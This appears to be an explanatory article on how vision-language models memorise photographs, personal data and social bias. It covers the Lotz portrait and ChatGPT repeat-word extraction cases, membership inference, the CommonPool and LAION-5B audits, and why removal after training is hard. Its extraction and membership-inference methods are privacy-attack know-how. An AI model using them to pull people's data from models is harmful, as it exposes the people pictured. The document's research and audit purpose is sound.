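# Memorised personal data, copyrighted images and social bias in vision-language models, and why they are hard to remove after training

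## What vision-language models are and what it means for them to memorise

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that learns from pictures and text, mostly photographs and drawings from the web with whatever captions came with them. People use these models to search photo libraries by description, ask questions about a picture, or make a new picture from a written request. Developers train them on hundreds of millions of pictures or more, and rarely ask permission from the people who took the pictures or appear in them.

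Vision-language models can reproduce some of what they were trained on. An image generator may reproduce a particular photograph, a chat model may correctly name a person from their face, and either may repeat a stereotype that is common in its training data. Only the reproduced photograph is clearly "memorisation", though people use the word for all three. A method that addresses one of these problems after training often does nothing for the others.

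### Three kinds of model

A *matching model* takes a picture and some text and scores how well they match. An *image-reading model* takes a picture and a question and answers in text. An *image generator* takes a text prompt and produces a picture, most often by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture that fits the prompt remains.

The best-known matching model is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Its image encoder turns a picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content, and its text encoder does the same for a *caption*, the text that accompanied the picture on the web. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is close to 1 when they point in the same direction. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million picture-caption pairs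 from the internet. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that, for each batch of N pairs, CLIP scores every picture against every caption, which gives an N × N table, and training raises the scores of the N true pairs and lowers the rest.

The two versions of CLIP used in *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) produce embeddings of 512 and 768 numbers, whereas a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150,000. The embedding of a photograph is therefore far too short to hold a faithful copy. A model stores whatever it keeps of its training pictures in its *parameters*, the numbers (often billions of them) that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training adjusts these numbers. *Fine-tuning* is further training that starts from existing parameters and uses a smaller, more specialised set of data.

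Developers seldom build the other two kinds of model from scratch. *How Much Can CLIP Benefit Vision-and-Language Tasks?* (2021) argued early on for using CLIP's image encoder in models that answer questions about pictures, because the encoders then in use had learned only a fixed list of visual concepts. This became common practice. In such a model, an image encoder extracts features from the picture, a connecting stage converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer (Liu, Le and Carlsson, *From Privacy Chains to ChainShield*, 2025). MiniGPT-4, for example, joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model.

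The first versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that features in much of the research on copied pictures, use CLIP's text encoder to turn the prompt into the embeddings that guide image generation. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) describes how CLIP can also score a generated picture against its prompt. Because developers reuse encoders in these ways, a link between a name and a face, or between a job and a sex, can enter a product through an encoder that its developer didn't train.

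Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, instead group models by training method, and warn that their groups overlap. The three kinds above overlap too, since some chat services both read and make pictures.

Remedies also depend heavily on whether a model is hosted or open-weight. A *hosted model* stays on its operator's computers, and users only send it prompts and receive outputs, so the operator can inspect both. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and then run it without filters, fine-tune it or examine its internals. Stable Diffusion is open-weight, while OpenAI offered its image generator DALL·E 3 as a hosted model through ChatGPT.

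### Memorisation and the words around it

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives definitions that both engineers and lawyers can use. A model has *memorised* a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. *Regurgitation* happens when a model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one, and it is also called *extraction* when the user intended to get the copy.

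The phrase "by any means" makes memorisation a property of the parameters, determined during training. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue from this that the model itself is a "copy" in copyright law's sense. Regurgitation and extraction happen later, when somebody uses the model. They offer Google Books as an analogy, which they admit is imperfect. Google stores scans of whole books but shows searchers only snippets, and it permanently withholds one complete page in every ten, although those pages remain in its database. Similarly, a filter on an image generator can stop a memorised photograph from reaching users without changing the parameters.

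Failing to extract training data from a model doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it. In 2023 researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to output passages of its training text, although OpenAI had said that its training methods prevented this. Cooper and Grimmelmann interpret this to mean that the passages had been in the model all along and only the extraction method was new. They add that no known method can guarantee that a model has not memorised something in its training data.

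A model can also reproduce text it has not memorised. ChatGPT will repeat a line of *Star Trek* on request, but it will repeat a newly invented parody of that line just as readily, so the repetition is not evidence of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of check into a rule for text models in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They compare material from the training data with similar material from outside it, and claim memorisation only where the model's chance of producing the text is too high for predictability alone to explain.

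Given the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on, OLMo 2 32B, a text model with public training data, completed the next ten tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly in 7.5% of cases. The rate was about 1.8% for passages written after its training cutoff, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable prose. Over fifty tokens, it matched 0.74% of the training passages and almost none (0.04%) of the unseen ones. The same reasoning should apply to images, so a near-exact copy is strong evidence of memorisation if the original is a cluttered family photograph, but almost none if it is a plain red circle.

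Cooper and colleagues also distinguish what a model has memorised from what someone could realistically extract from it. If a model produces an item with probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 10⁻²¹, it takes about 3 × 10²¹ tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the item. In their test of Llama 3.1 70B, a text model from Meta, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* met the threshold for memorisation, but only 12.3% of the book could be extracted within 100,000 tries.

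Matching models fit these definitions badly, because they output no pictures or sentences that anyone could hold up against the original. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, get around this by training two CLIP models, *f* with a given picture *I* and caption *T* in the data and *g* without them, and taking the difference:

CLIPMem(*I*, *T*) = A(*f*, *I*, *T*) − A(*g*, *I*, *T*)

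A is an alignment score that measures how well the picture and caption match each other, minus how well each matches unrelated captions and pictures on average. An easy pair, such as a clear photo of a dog with the caption "a dog", scores high whether or not the model was trained on it, so the difference between the two models is small. Pairs with wrong captions show the largest differences. Training two models for every pair would take far too much computing, so the researchers left out pairs in large groups. This is a looser sense of "memorise", because a large difference shows that the pair affected the model but not that anyone could recover the picture.

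*Membership inference* is weaker still, because it tests whether a given item was in the training data but doesn't recover the item. The evidence is statistical, since models tend to respond more confidently to items they were trained on. A positive result can still do harm. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on hospital records, where showing that someone's record was in the data reveals that the person was a patient. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) stresses that the test can also protect people, because many developers don't disclose their training data and people have few other ways to check whether a model was trained on their pictures.

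Researchers disagree about how well membership inference works on large models. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the signal is weak in models that pass over very large datasets only a few times. Yet *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) reports effective inference from a single sample, on both open and closed models, without access to their internals. If the unseen pictures used for comparison differ from the training pictures in date or style, a method can do well by detecting that difference, so a positive result for one picture suggests, but does not prove, that it was in the training data.

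The "memory" feature in chatbots is separate from memorisation. KC and colleagues point out that it stores a user's earlier statements where people can look them up and delete them, which nobody can do with facts held in parameters.

### Four test cases

The standard example of a near-exact copy of a photograph is a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist. Stable Diffusion's training data included the portrait, captioned "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". When researchers prompted the model with only her name, it produced the same portrait, grainier and slightly shifted. Many other pictures would have suited that prompt, so the model had memorised this one. Because the researchers were trying to get the copy, this is also extraction.

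Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of DALL·E 3 pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. Vader is recognisable, but no such picture existed for the model to copy, so by their definition the pictures were not memorised. The model combined what it had learned about Vader and about bicycle accidents. Cooper and Grimmelmann allow that a part, such as the helmet, might be a near-exact copy from a training picture, which researchers would miss because they normally compare whole pictures. The Vader pictures may still infringe copyright. Deleting a studio's pictures from the training data may not stop a model from drawing its characters. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) shows this with CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data held no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could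 still draw him because the data included people's own snapshots with the character in them.

When Liu and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6, an image-reading model, to identify the person in a photograph, it correctly answered David Beckham. They had removed pictures with legible text, so the model probably didn't read his name in the picture. There are at least two other explanations. The model may have learned Beckham's face from hundreds of captioned pictures, in which case it would also recognise him in a new photograph. Or it may have recalled the caption of one particular photograph, in which case it would fail on others. The first explanation is much more likely for a footballer that famous. But if a private person has only one captioned picture online, recalling that caption is nearly the only way a model could name them, apart from a lucky guess or a clue in the scene.

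Even then, it is uncertain whether the model has memorised the caption, because two words may not be a "substantial portion" of it, and the Wikipedia results show that a short match is weak evidence. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that a model could also memorise isolated facts, such as social security numbers, but their definition concerns copies. This makes the definition awkward to apply here, since the name may be the part of the caption that causes the harm.

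*Social bias* is a systematic difference in how a model describes, labels or depicts people from different groups, to the disadvantage of some of them. For example, an image generator given the prompt "a nurse" a hundred times might return a hundred women. No single picture would be objectionable, and none need resemble a training picture, so the bias appears only across the set. This is different from memorisation, although one of the hundred pictures could also be a copy of a stock photograph.

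### Recall, inference and group patterns

People also often confuse memorisation with inference, in which the model works out a private fact from the user's own picture. None of the four cases involves this. In April 2025 users began uploading photographs of dimly lit bars and ordinary street corners to ChatGPT, which quickly and often correctly worked out where they had been taken. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe the model in such cases as an "inference engine", as opposed to a "data-store" that gives back training data. The model has learned what street signs and shopfronts look like in different cities, and can apply this to a photograph that may be only an hour old, too recent to be in its training data.

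Mireshghallah and Li think researchers have their priorities wrong. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025, placing 48.4% under leakage of training data and 5.8% under inference of personal attributes. These counts don't measure how much harm either problem does. Their claim that verbatim copying is "overrated" rests mainly on evidence from text models, which can't show whether it holds for images. They have better grounds for treating leakage and inference as separate problems.

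The remedy depends on what needs to be removed. With recall, someone can identify the photograph the model has memorised. A developer can then retrain the model without that photograph or try *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data (the *forget set*) had never been in its training, while keeping its performance on other data (the *retain set*). Both methods aim for *erasure*, the removal of the stored information. The developer can also use *suppression*, which here means comparing outputs with the photograph and blocking any match, while the information stays in the model.

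When a model infers personal information instead of recalling it, there may be nothing to erase. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without any of one person's records. A user then types in a few facts about that person, and the model still reveals their state of health because it has learned from the records of similar people. Developers can still limit what the model answers, for example by having it refuse to say where someone took a photograph, but this also turns away users who want help with an old family album. People can also alter their pictures before they post them, as with Liu and colleagues' ChainShield method, which makes changes too faint to see that push a model towards harmless answers.

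A group pattern comes from many training items together, so no one can remove it by asking for a particular item to be deleted. Removing one picture of a nurse, or a thousand, does little if the proportions among the rest stay the same. The developer has to change those proportions, or how the model represents nurses, and then check the result across many outputs. Someone must also decide, for example, whether a generator should match the actual share of women among nurses or show men and women equally often, because the training data can't determine which is right.

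## What web-scraped training data contains and what cleaning misses

To delete one person's photograph from the training data, or to change how often the data shows women as nurses, a developer has to know what the data contains. Developers know this only roughly for web-scraped data, because software collects the pictures and nobody could look through several billion of them. The best-studied example is CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion picture-caption pairs. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues presented it in *DATACOMP* (2023), a project for comparing ways of choosing training data.

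### From upload to training set

Suppose a graphic designer posted a résumé as an image on a personal website in 2016, and Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives much of the web, saved a copy of the page. Gadre and colleagues later searched Common Crawl's archives from 2014 to 2022 for images. They recorded each image's web address and used its *alt text*, a short description meant mainly for people who can't see the image, as the caption. They didn't keep the address of the page each image appeared on, so someone who finds the résumé in their list can't easily tell whether it came from the designer's own site, a news article or a leak.

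After removing repeated pairs of image address and caption, the researchers had about 88 billion candidates. They tried to download about 40 billion and succeeded with 16.8 billion. Filters for obscene, sexual or threatening captions and for sexually explicit pictures removed about 19% of these, leaving 13.6 billion. The researchers then removed near-copies of the pictures they planned to test models on, which left 13.1 billion, and drew 12.8 billion of those at random.

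The résumé would pass all these steps, since it is neither obscene nor a test picture. The published steps remove repeated address-caption pairs and copies of test pictures, but not the same picture at two different web addresses. Two copies of the résumé could therefore stay in the data, and models memorise repeated pictures more readily.

The only step Gadre and colleagues took to protect privacy was to run a face detector over the pictures and record where it found faces, so that the download script could blur them. They did not search for names, phone numbers or identity numbers.

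Gadre and colleagues released CommonPool as a table of image URLs, captions and technical details, without the images. Anyone who wants the images runs a script that fetches each one from the site that hosts it, so every new user scrapes the web again. By 2025 users had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times. Gadre and colleagues intended CommonPool for academic research, but the table's licence also allows commercial use.

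### What an audit of CommonPool found

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a random sample of 12.8 million image-text pairs, one thousandth of the full dataset. They downloaded the sample in April 2025 using the download script's default settings. They used text-recognition software to read text in the images, then ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that flags names, card numbers and other personal details. Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for identity numbers, so its raw totals are unreliable. The researchers used its flags and keyword searches to decide what to look at, and counted only what they could confirm by eye.

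Researchers found images of credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates in the web-scraped dataset CommonPool. One image showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Another showed a military document with a person's social security number. Someone had posted it to a social media account in that person's name, but CommonPool's copy came from a different image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

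Their most careful count was of résumés. A keyword search turned up 3,634 pictures that they could still download, and 805 of these showed legible résumés or cover letters that were not obviously fake. For 168 of the 805, they found a public profile or news story that matched the document on at least three details, such as job title, city and university. Most gave contact details, and some disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the person's children.

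Since the sample is a random thousandth of CommonPool, 168 résumés suggest about 168,000 in the full list. The error in this estimate depends mainly on the number of résumés found, and hardly at all on the fraction of the list sampled. For a rare item, the typical sampling error is about the square root of the count, which here is about 13 résumés, or 8%. An ordinary 95% interval would run from about 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues used a wider interval, from 136,000 to 200,000, because they were making several estimates at once, and "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range. The same method would be too imprecise to be useful for something they had seen only three or four times. They give only examples of passports and credit cards, not totals.

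The figure of 136,000 is also low for reasons unrelated to sampling. The keywords were in English, the text-recognition software missed some writing, and about a fifth of the links no longer worked. Most importantly, the check against public profiles excluded anyone who didn't have one. If most of the 805 résumés were genuine, the full list would contain several hundred thousand.

To check face detection, the researchers compared SCRFD, the free detector that CommonPool relies on, with Rekognition, Amazon's commercial detector, on 100,000 random pictures. In 1,445 pictures, Rekognition reported a face and SCRFD reported none. The researchers inspected them all and found that 854 showed real people, 357 showed drawings and 234 showed no face. At that rate, SCRFD would miss real people in about 109 million pictures in the full list, with an interval of 100 to 119 million. This estimate leaves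 out faces that both detectors missed and group photographs in which SCRFD caught only some of the faces. The misses were predictable, since Gadre and colleagues had already found that SCRFD caught about 91% of faces.

Most of the hundred million unblurred faces were tiny, covering less than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20), so few people could be recognised from them. However, 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name, in the caption or in the picture itself, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Scaled up, the 52 correspond to very roughly 7 million pictures with both a name and an unblurred face, which seem a more serious problem than the hundred million faces overall.

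Photographs can also carry hidden data from the camera, which the download script extracts and saves. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a location field. Of the 5,000 the researchers examined, 28.6% gave a precise latitude and longitude. A matching model such as CLIP trains on only the picture and the caption, so the risk comes from people who download the dataset rather than from a model memorising the coordinates.

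### LAION-5B and its cleaned release

CommonPool followed a similar dataset, LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. LAION-5B listed more than 5 billion image-text pairs, also from Common Crawl, and the two lists overlap substantially. LAION-5B matters more for the models people use, because developers trained Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen on parts of it.

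The first well-known privacy complaint came in 2022, when an artist found photographs from their own medical record in the dataset. As Hong and colleagues recount, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting the photographs was responsible, because LAION's team "are not hosting any of these images". This was true, but it left the artist to track down every site with a copy and did nothing about copies developers had already downloaded.

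In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023), Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that LAION-5B contained many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. LAION had filtered for such material before releasing the dataset. Thiel found most of the images by comparing *hashes*, short codes computed from files, with child-protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images, so nobody had to view them. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash also matches a resized or slightly altered copy. Thiel also used classifiers and searches for similar pictures, which turned up new images that outside organisations then confirmed.

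LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023 and asked everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. It released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) said it had compared its list with about 16 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, plus about 3,000 from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as exposing private information about children, although it could confirm this for only some of them. A stricter filter for sexual content removed tens of millions more, leaving about 5.5 billion pairs.

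LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims that the dataset held many thousands of such links. The number is a reasonable bound on material its partners already knew about, and many of the links were probably dead, but it doesn't bound the amount of unknown material. By LAION's figures, the two child-protection organisations' lists accounted for at most 1,147 of the matches, so about half came only from Thiel's hashes. LAION also matched cryptographic hashes, which miss a known picture if someone has cropped it or saved it again. It concluded that the best current filters are not reliable enough on their own, and advised other dataset builders to use hash lists as well.

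LAION suggested that people who still had the old list compare it with the new one and delete any entries that had been removed. There are tens of millions of these entries and nearly all are harmless, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links led to abuse images. But LAION could only ask people to delete them. The Stanford Internet Observatory had already warned in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that an open dataset is hard to clean or withdraw when no central authority hosts the pictures.

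Cleaning the list also doesn't affect a model that has finished training, because the model runs on its parameters, without the list or the pictures. Deleting an entry changes only what future developers download. Even if a developer retrained an open-weight model or tried unlearning, anyone with a copy could keep using the old version. Partnership on AI (2024) described an older open-weight model, trained on the uncleaned data, that offenders still widely used almost a year after the withdrawal.

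Developers can filter the data again before training. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had done so with LAION's data, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). But LAION's own filtering had missed at least a thousand links, so the statement is hard to rely on without knowing what Stability AI's filter missed.

### Opt-outs, robots.txt and blurring

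People can object to the use of their pictures in several ways, but each requires a particular person to act at the right time, often someone other than the person pictured.

Site owners can restrict crawlers in advance with *robots.txt*, a file that lists which automated visitors may fetch which parts of a site. Common Crawl obeys these files. But the archives behind CommonPool end in 2022, and few site owners had reason to think about AI training before August 2023, when, according to PPC Land, OpenAI first gave them a named crawler to block.

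Many site owners have since decided to block AI crawlers. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied the 50 web domains that supply the most English-captioned pictures in a sample of CommonPool. Among pictures from sites whose robots.txt they could read, 48% came from sites that now block OpenAI's crawler completely, while fewer than 2% came from sites that ban all crawlers. These newer restrictions have little effect on CommonPool, because its download script doesn't identify itself as an AI company's crawler and doesn't check robots.txt. The script does respect an opt-out tag on an individual picture, but a site owner would have to tag every picture on the site.

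Lee and colleagues found that about 60% of the pictures from the top 50 domains came from sites whose terms of service forbid scraping. This figure covers less than half of the English-language sample, and it is uncertain even there, because many of the pictures' addresses belong to storage companies such as Amazon, whose terms don't show what the photographer or the original website allowed. The address of the page each picture appeared on would have made this possible to check, but the people who built CommonPool and LAION-5B left it out.

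Copyright notices and watermarks stay with the picture, but software is poor at detecting watermarks. Lee and colleagues estimated from a sample that about 122 million English-language entries in CommonPool carry a copyright notice, mostly in camera data that isn't visible in the picture. They also checked 955 pictures by hand and found watermarks on 11%. LAION-5B comes with a score for how likely each picture is to have a watermark. In a hand-checked sample, the score at its usual cut-off caught only 51% of the watermarked pictures, and only 34% of the pictures it flagged had a watermark, so a developer who filtered by it would also discard many unmarked pictures.

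People whose data is in a training set are usually the last to be able to act, and they have the least information. Hugging Face, the platform that distributes CommonPool, links to a tool from Spawning that lets people search the dataset and request removal. To use it, the designer with the résumé would have to know that CommonPool exists, suspect that the résumé is in it and then find it. Even a successful request would not delete copies that others had already downloaded. LAION offered a similar search tool that is now offline, and Hong and colleagues point out that such tools also help people look up somebody else. Publishers have the same timing problem. OpenAI lets them block its crawler, but Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) describes the option as applying to future training.

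The dataset's download script blurs faces by default, but users can turn this off by changing a setting, and the recorded positions of the faces make it easy to cut them out instead. Gadre and colleagues found that blurring barely affected a model's performance, so there is little technical reason to turn it off. Blurring doesn't make the pictures anonymous, though, because the script leaves captions unchanged. Hong and colleagues found 142 image-caption pairs that linked a full name to the person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed a face, and the detector had marked faces in only 119. Even in those 119, the name and the sensitive detail would remain in the caption.

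### What developers disclose

Outside researchers could carry out these audits, and find the abuse images in LAION-5B, because CommonPool and LAION-5B are public. LAION makes this argument for open datasets, and it is a fair one. The leading developers don't publish their training data, only much less detailed information about it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a summary should list large public datasets, name the crawlers used and give the period of collection. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades the summaries. Its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but have none, including Google's image generator Imagen 4 Fast.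 On a scale from A+ to F, OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Midjourney received a D and a D+. Developers can evidently do better, since Bria AI, a smaller maker of image generators, received a B+ and an A+.

AIAL found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the official template asks for them. Most developers that used Common Crawl did not give the version, so nobody can work out which pages were included. Disclosures under a similar Californian law are just as general. For example, Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* lists its sources as content crawled from the public web, public repositories, and data from third parties and users.

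OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says the company uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information", and Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Data Summary* describes classifiers that remove sensitive content from data in which pictures of people get "special attention". Neither statement includes an error rate. CommonPool's face detector caught about nine in ten faces but still missed faces in around 100 million pictures, so OpenAI's filtering could "reduce" personal information and still leave a large amount of it. The designer can search CommonPool for the résumé but has no comparable way to search the data behind OpenAI's or Microsoft's image generators.

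## How training stores individual images

During training, the model processes a picture, a formula called the *loss* measures the model's error, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Most pictures, such as the thousands of similar beach photographs in any web dataset, affect the parameters mainly through what they have in common. A few leave enough detail in the parameters for someone to recover a near-exact copy. How this happens depends on the loss, which differs between image generators and matching models.

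### Learning to remove noise

To train a diffusion model, the software mixes a picture *x* with random noise *z*:

noisy picture = √*a* × *x* + √(1 − *a*) × *z*

Here *a* sets the noise level, from 1 for the clean picture down to almost 0 for nearly pure noise. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. The loss is the squared error of that estimate:

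loss = ‖*z* − estimated noise‖²

During training, the model estimates the noise added to many pictures at random noise levels. Subtracting the noise from a noisy picture leaves the clean picture, so an estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean picture. Stable Diffusion uses the same method on compressed versions of the pictures to reduce computation.

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise. At each step it estimates the noise, uses that estimate to calculate a clean picture, and mixes that picture with a little less noise than before. After perhaps 50 steps, no noise is left.

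This loss does not penalise copying. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) points out that it has an exact best solution. For a given noisy picture, the best estimate of the clean one is a weighted average of all the training pictures, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy picture. As the noise decreases, a single training picture takes almost all the weight, so a model that minimised the loss perfectly could output only copies. Real models produce new pictures because they have too few parameters to reach this solution or because training stops before they do.

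Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a variant called *rectified flow*, in which the network estimates the difference *x* − *z* instead of the noise. An exact estimate would still reveal the picture, so the same problem arises. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) developed a membership inference test for these models and found that they also hold information specific to their training pictures.

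### How guidance pulls an output towards one picture

Developers leave out the caption for some training examples, so the network also learns to estimate noise without one. When someone enters a prompt, the model makes both estimates at every step and combines them by a formula called *classifier-free guidance*:

guided estimate = *g* × (estimate with the prompt) + (1 − *g*) × (estimate without it)

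The guidance scale *g* is greater than 1, and researchers often use about 7.5. The formula exaggerates the prompt's effect, so the picture fits the prompt more closely. The same formula applies to the estimates of the clean picture.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, showed how this affects a memorised picture. At the first step the input is pure noise, so the estimate without the prompt is close to the average of all the training pictures. The estimate with an ordinary prompt such as "a dog" is a blurry average of many dogs, but with the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" it is already close to the portrait the model has memorised.

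Suppose that a certain pixel has an average brightness of 0.50 across the training data, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a brightness of 0.60 in the portrait. With *g* = 7.5 and invented values for the later steps, the guided estimate would change like this:

| Step | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Guided estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Middle | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
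| Last | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Guidance multiplies the portrait's difference from the average by 7.5 at every pixel, so the first guided estimate is an exaggerated version of the portrait, with some pixels brighter than white. The model mixes this estimate into the noise and uses the result as the input for both estimates at the next step. The estimate without the prompt therefore also starts to move towards the portrait, although it never receives the name. Once both estimates match the portrait, there is no difference between them for guidance to multiply, and the output is a copy.

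The estimate of 0.60 at the first step comes from training. When a picture is almost entirely noise, the network can't recover its content. An error in the estimated noise also produces a much larger error in the estimated picture, about tenfold at *a* = 0.01. The loss at this noise level can be extremely low only if the caption alone is enough to identify the picture. Kim and colleagues prove that a low enough loss makes the portrait appear at the first step with high probability.

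Kim and colleagues tested this account on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 446 prompts from its training captions, making 20 pictures for each. For 135 prompts, at least one output was a near-copy of the training picture. For these prompts, the estimates made with the prompt were closer to the training picture from the first step and moved sharply closer over the next few. For the other prompts, they tended to move away. The proofs assume that the network makes the best possible estimates and have not been extended to flow models, so the account is plausible but untested for FLUX.

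How the prompt is encoded also matters. The CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.4 always outputs 77 embeddings, one for each token. If the prompt is shorter, the software fills the remaining places by repeating the end-of-text marker. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, point out that CLIP's training directly optimises only this marker's embedding, which has to represent the whole caption. A short prompt therefore gives the generator dozens of near-identical summaries of the caption. All previously reported memorised prompts were shorter than 40 tokens.

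Kim and No tested 458 prompts that reliably reproduced a training picture, blanking out different embeddings and comparing each new output with the original output. On their similarity scale, 1 is identical and anything above 0.5 counts as a copy. The average similarity was 0.42 after blanking out the prompt's own words, 0.07 after blanking out the padding, and 0.14 after replacing the repeated end markers with exclamation marks. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also reduces copying partly by weakening the padding. Because these experiments changed the input to a model that had already finished training, they are good evidence that padding triggers the copies but weaker evidence that it caused the model to store the pictures.

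### The contrastive loss and déjà vu

Matching models have a different loss, based on the table of scores for each batch. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the cosine score of picture *i* with caption *j*, then for a batch of *N* pairs:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log [ exp(*s*(*i*, *i*)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)/τ) ]

The fraction in square brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption. The *temperature* τ sets how strongly small differences in score affect this probability. With two pairs and τ = 0.1, if a picture scores 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other, the right caption has a probability of 73%. Raising the first score to 0.5 raises the probability to 95% and lowers the loss.

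A model can usually reduce its training loss by learning what words mean, such as that "dog" goes with pictures of dogs. But if a caption is a camera's file name or describes a different photograph, general knowledge doesn't help, and the model can reduce the loss only by memorising that particular pair.

It's hard to tell whether a model has memorised an individual image or is making a good guess. A model that links water with black swans may have memorised one photograph, or most of its training pictures of water may have included black swans. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) tested whether image-only models could identify the main object in a picture from a piece of the background. *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) adapted the idea to models trained on captioned pictures, which often contain many objects.

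They drew two random sets of image-caption pairs with no overlap, A and B, and trained a CLIP-style model on each, model A and model B. They then took a caption from set A, such as "A group of birds sitting on a wooden platform", had each model retrieve the best-matching pictures from a separate public collection, and counted how many of the objects in the original photograph also appeared in the retrieved pictures. Both models could use the caption and general associations, but only model A had trained on that photograph. If model A consistently recovers more of the objects, it must have learned something from the photograph. As Bordes and colleagues note, this can include objects that the caption doesn't mention.

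For the birds, model A's pictures contained 7 of the 11 objects in the photograph, and model B's contained 1. But only a quarter of the objects in model A's pictures were in the photograph, so someone without the original could not have told which ones were right.

To measure memorisation across a whole training set, Jayaraman and colleagues took the percentage of pictures for which model A recovered more of the objects than model B, and subtracted the percentage for which it recovered fewer. Without memorisation the result would be about zero. It was 16.7 points for models trained on 1 million pairs, 9.2 for 10 million and 3.7 for 50 million. The result also depends on the collection searched, rising to 27.5, 15.2 and 5.7 when they used 50 million web pictures instead of the 1.28 million in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

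The models also memorised some pairs far more than others, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's CLIP had far more training pairs, so its average may be even lower, but that would be weak evidence about its most memorised pictures. The test also recovers kinds of object, such as birds or a chair, not faces or names. It shows that the model kept details of a particular picture, but much less than a copy.

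### Why some pictures stay and others don't

The best-known cause of memorisation is repetition in the training data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that many of the images easiest to extract from Stable Diffusion appeared more than 100 times in its training data. But *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching* (2026) cites a set of about 2,500 celebrity faces in which five copies were enough to increase memorisation. Its own experiments suggest that the rest of the training data also affects how much of a repeated image a model memorises.

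Captions seem to matter about as much as duplicates. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, found that models trained without captions often didn't copy pictures, whereas copying was common in models trained with them. A related workshop paper, Somepalli's *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models* (2023), reports that duplicating a picture together with its caption increased memorisation, while duplicating only the picture did not and sometimes even reduced it. This may be because a model trained on a hundred copies of a portrait under one unusual caption learns to produce that picture from those words, whereas a hundred different captions give it no single phrase to associate with the picture.

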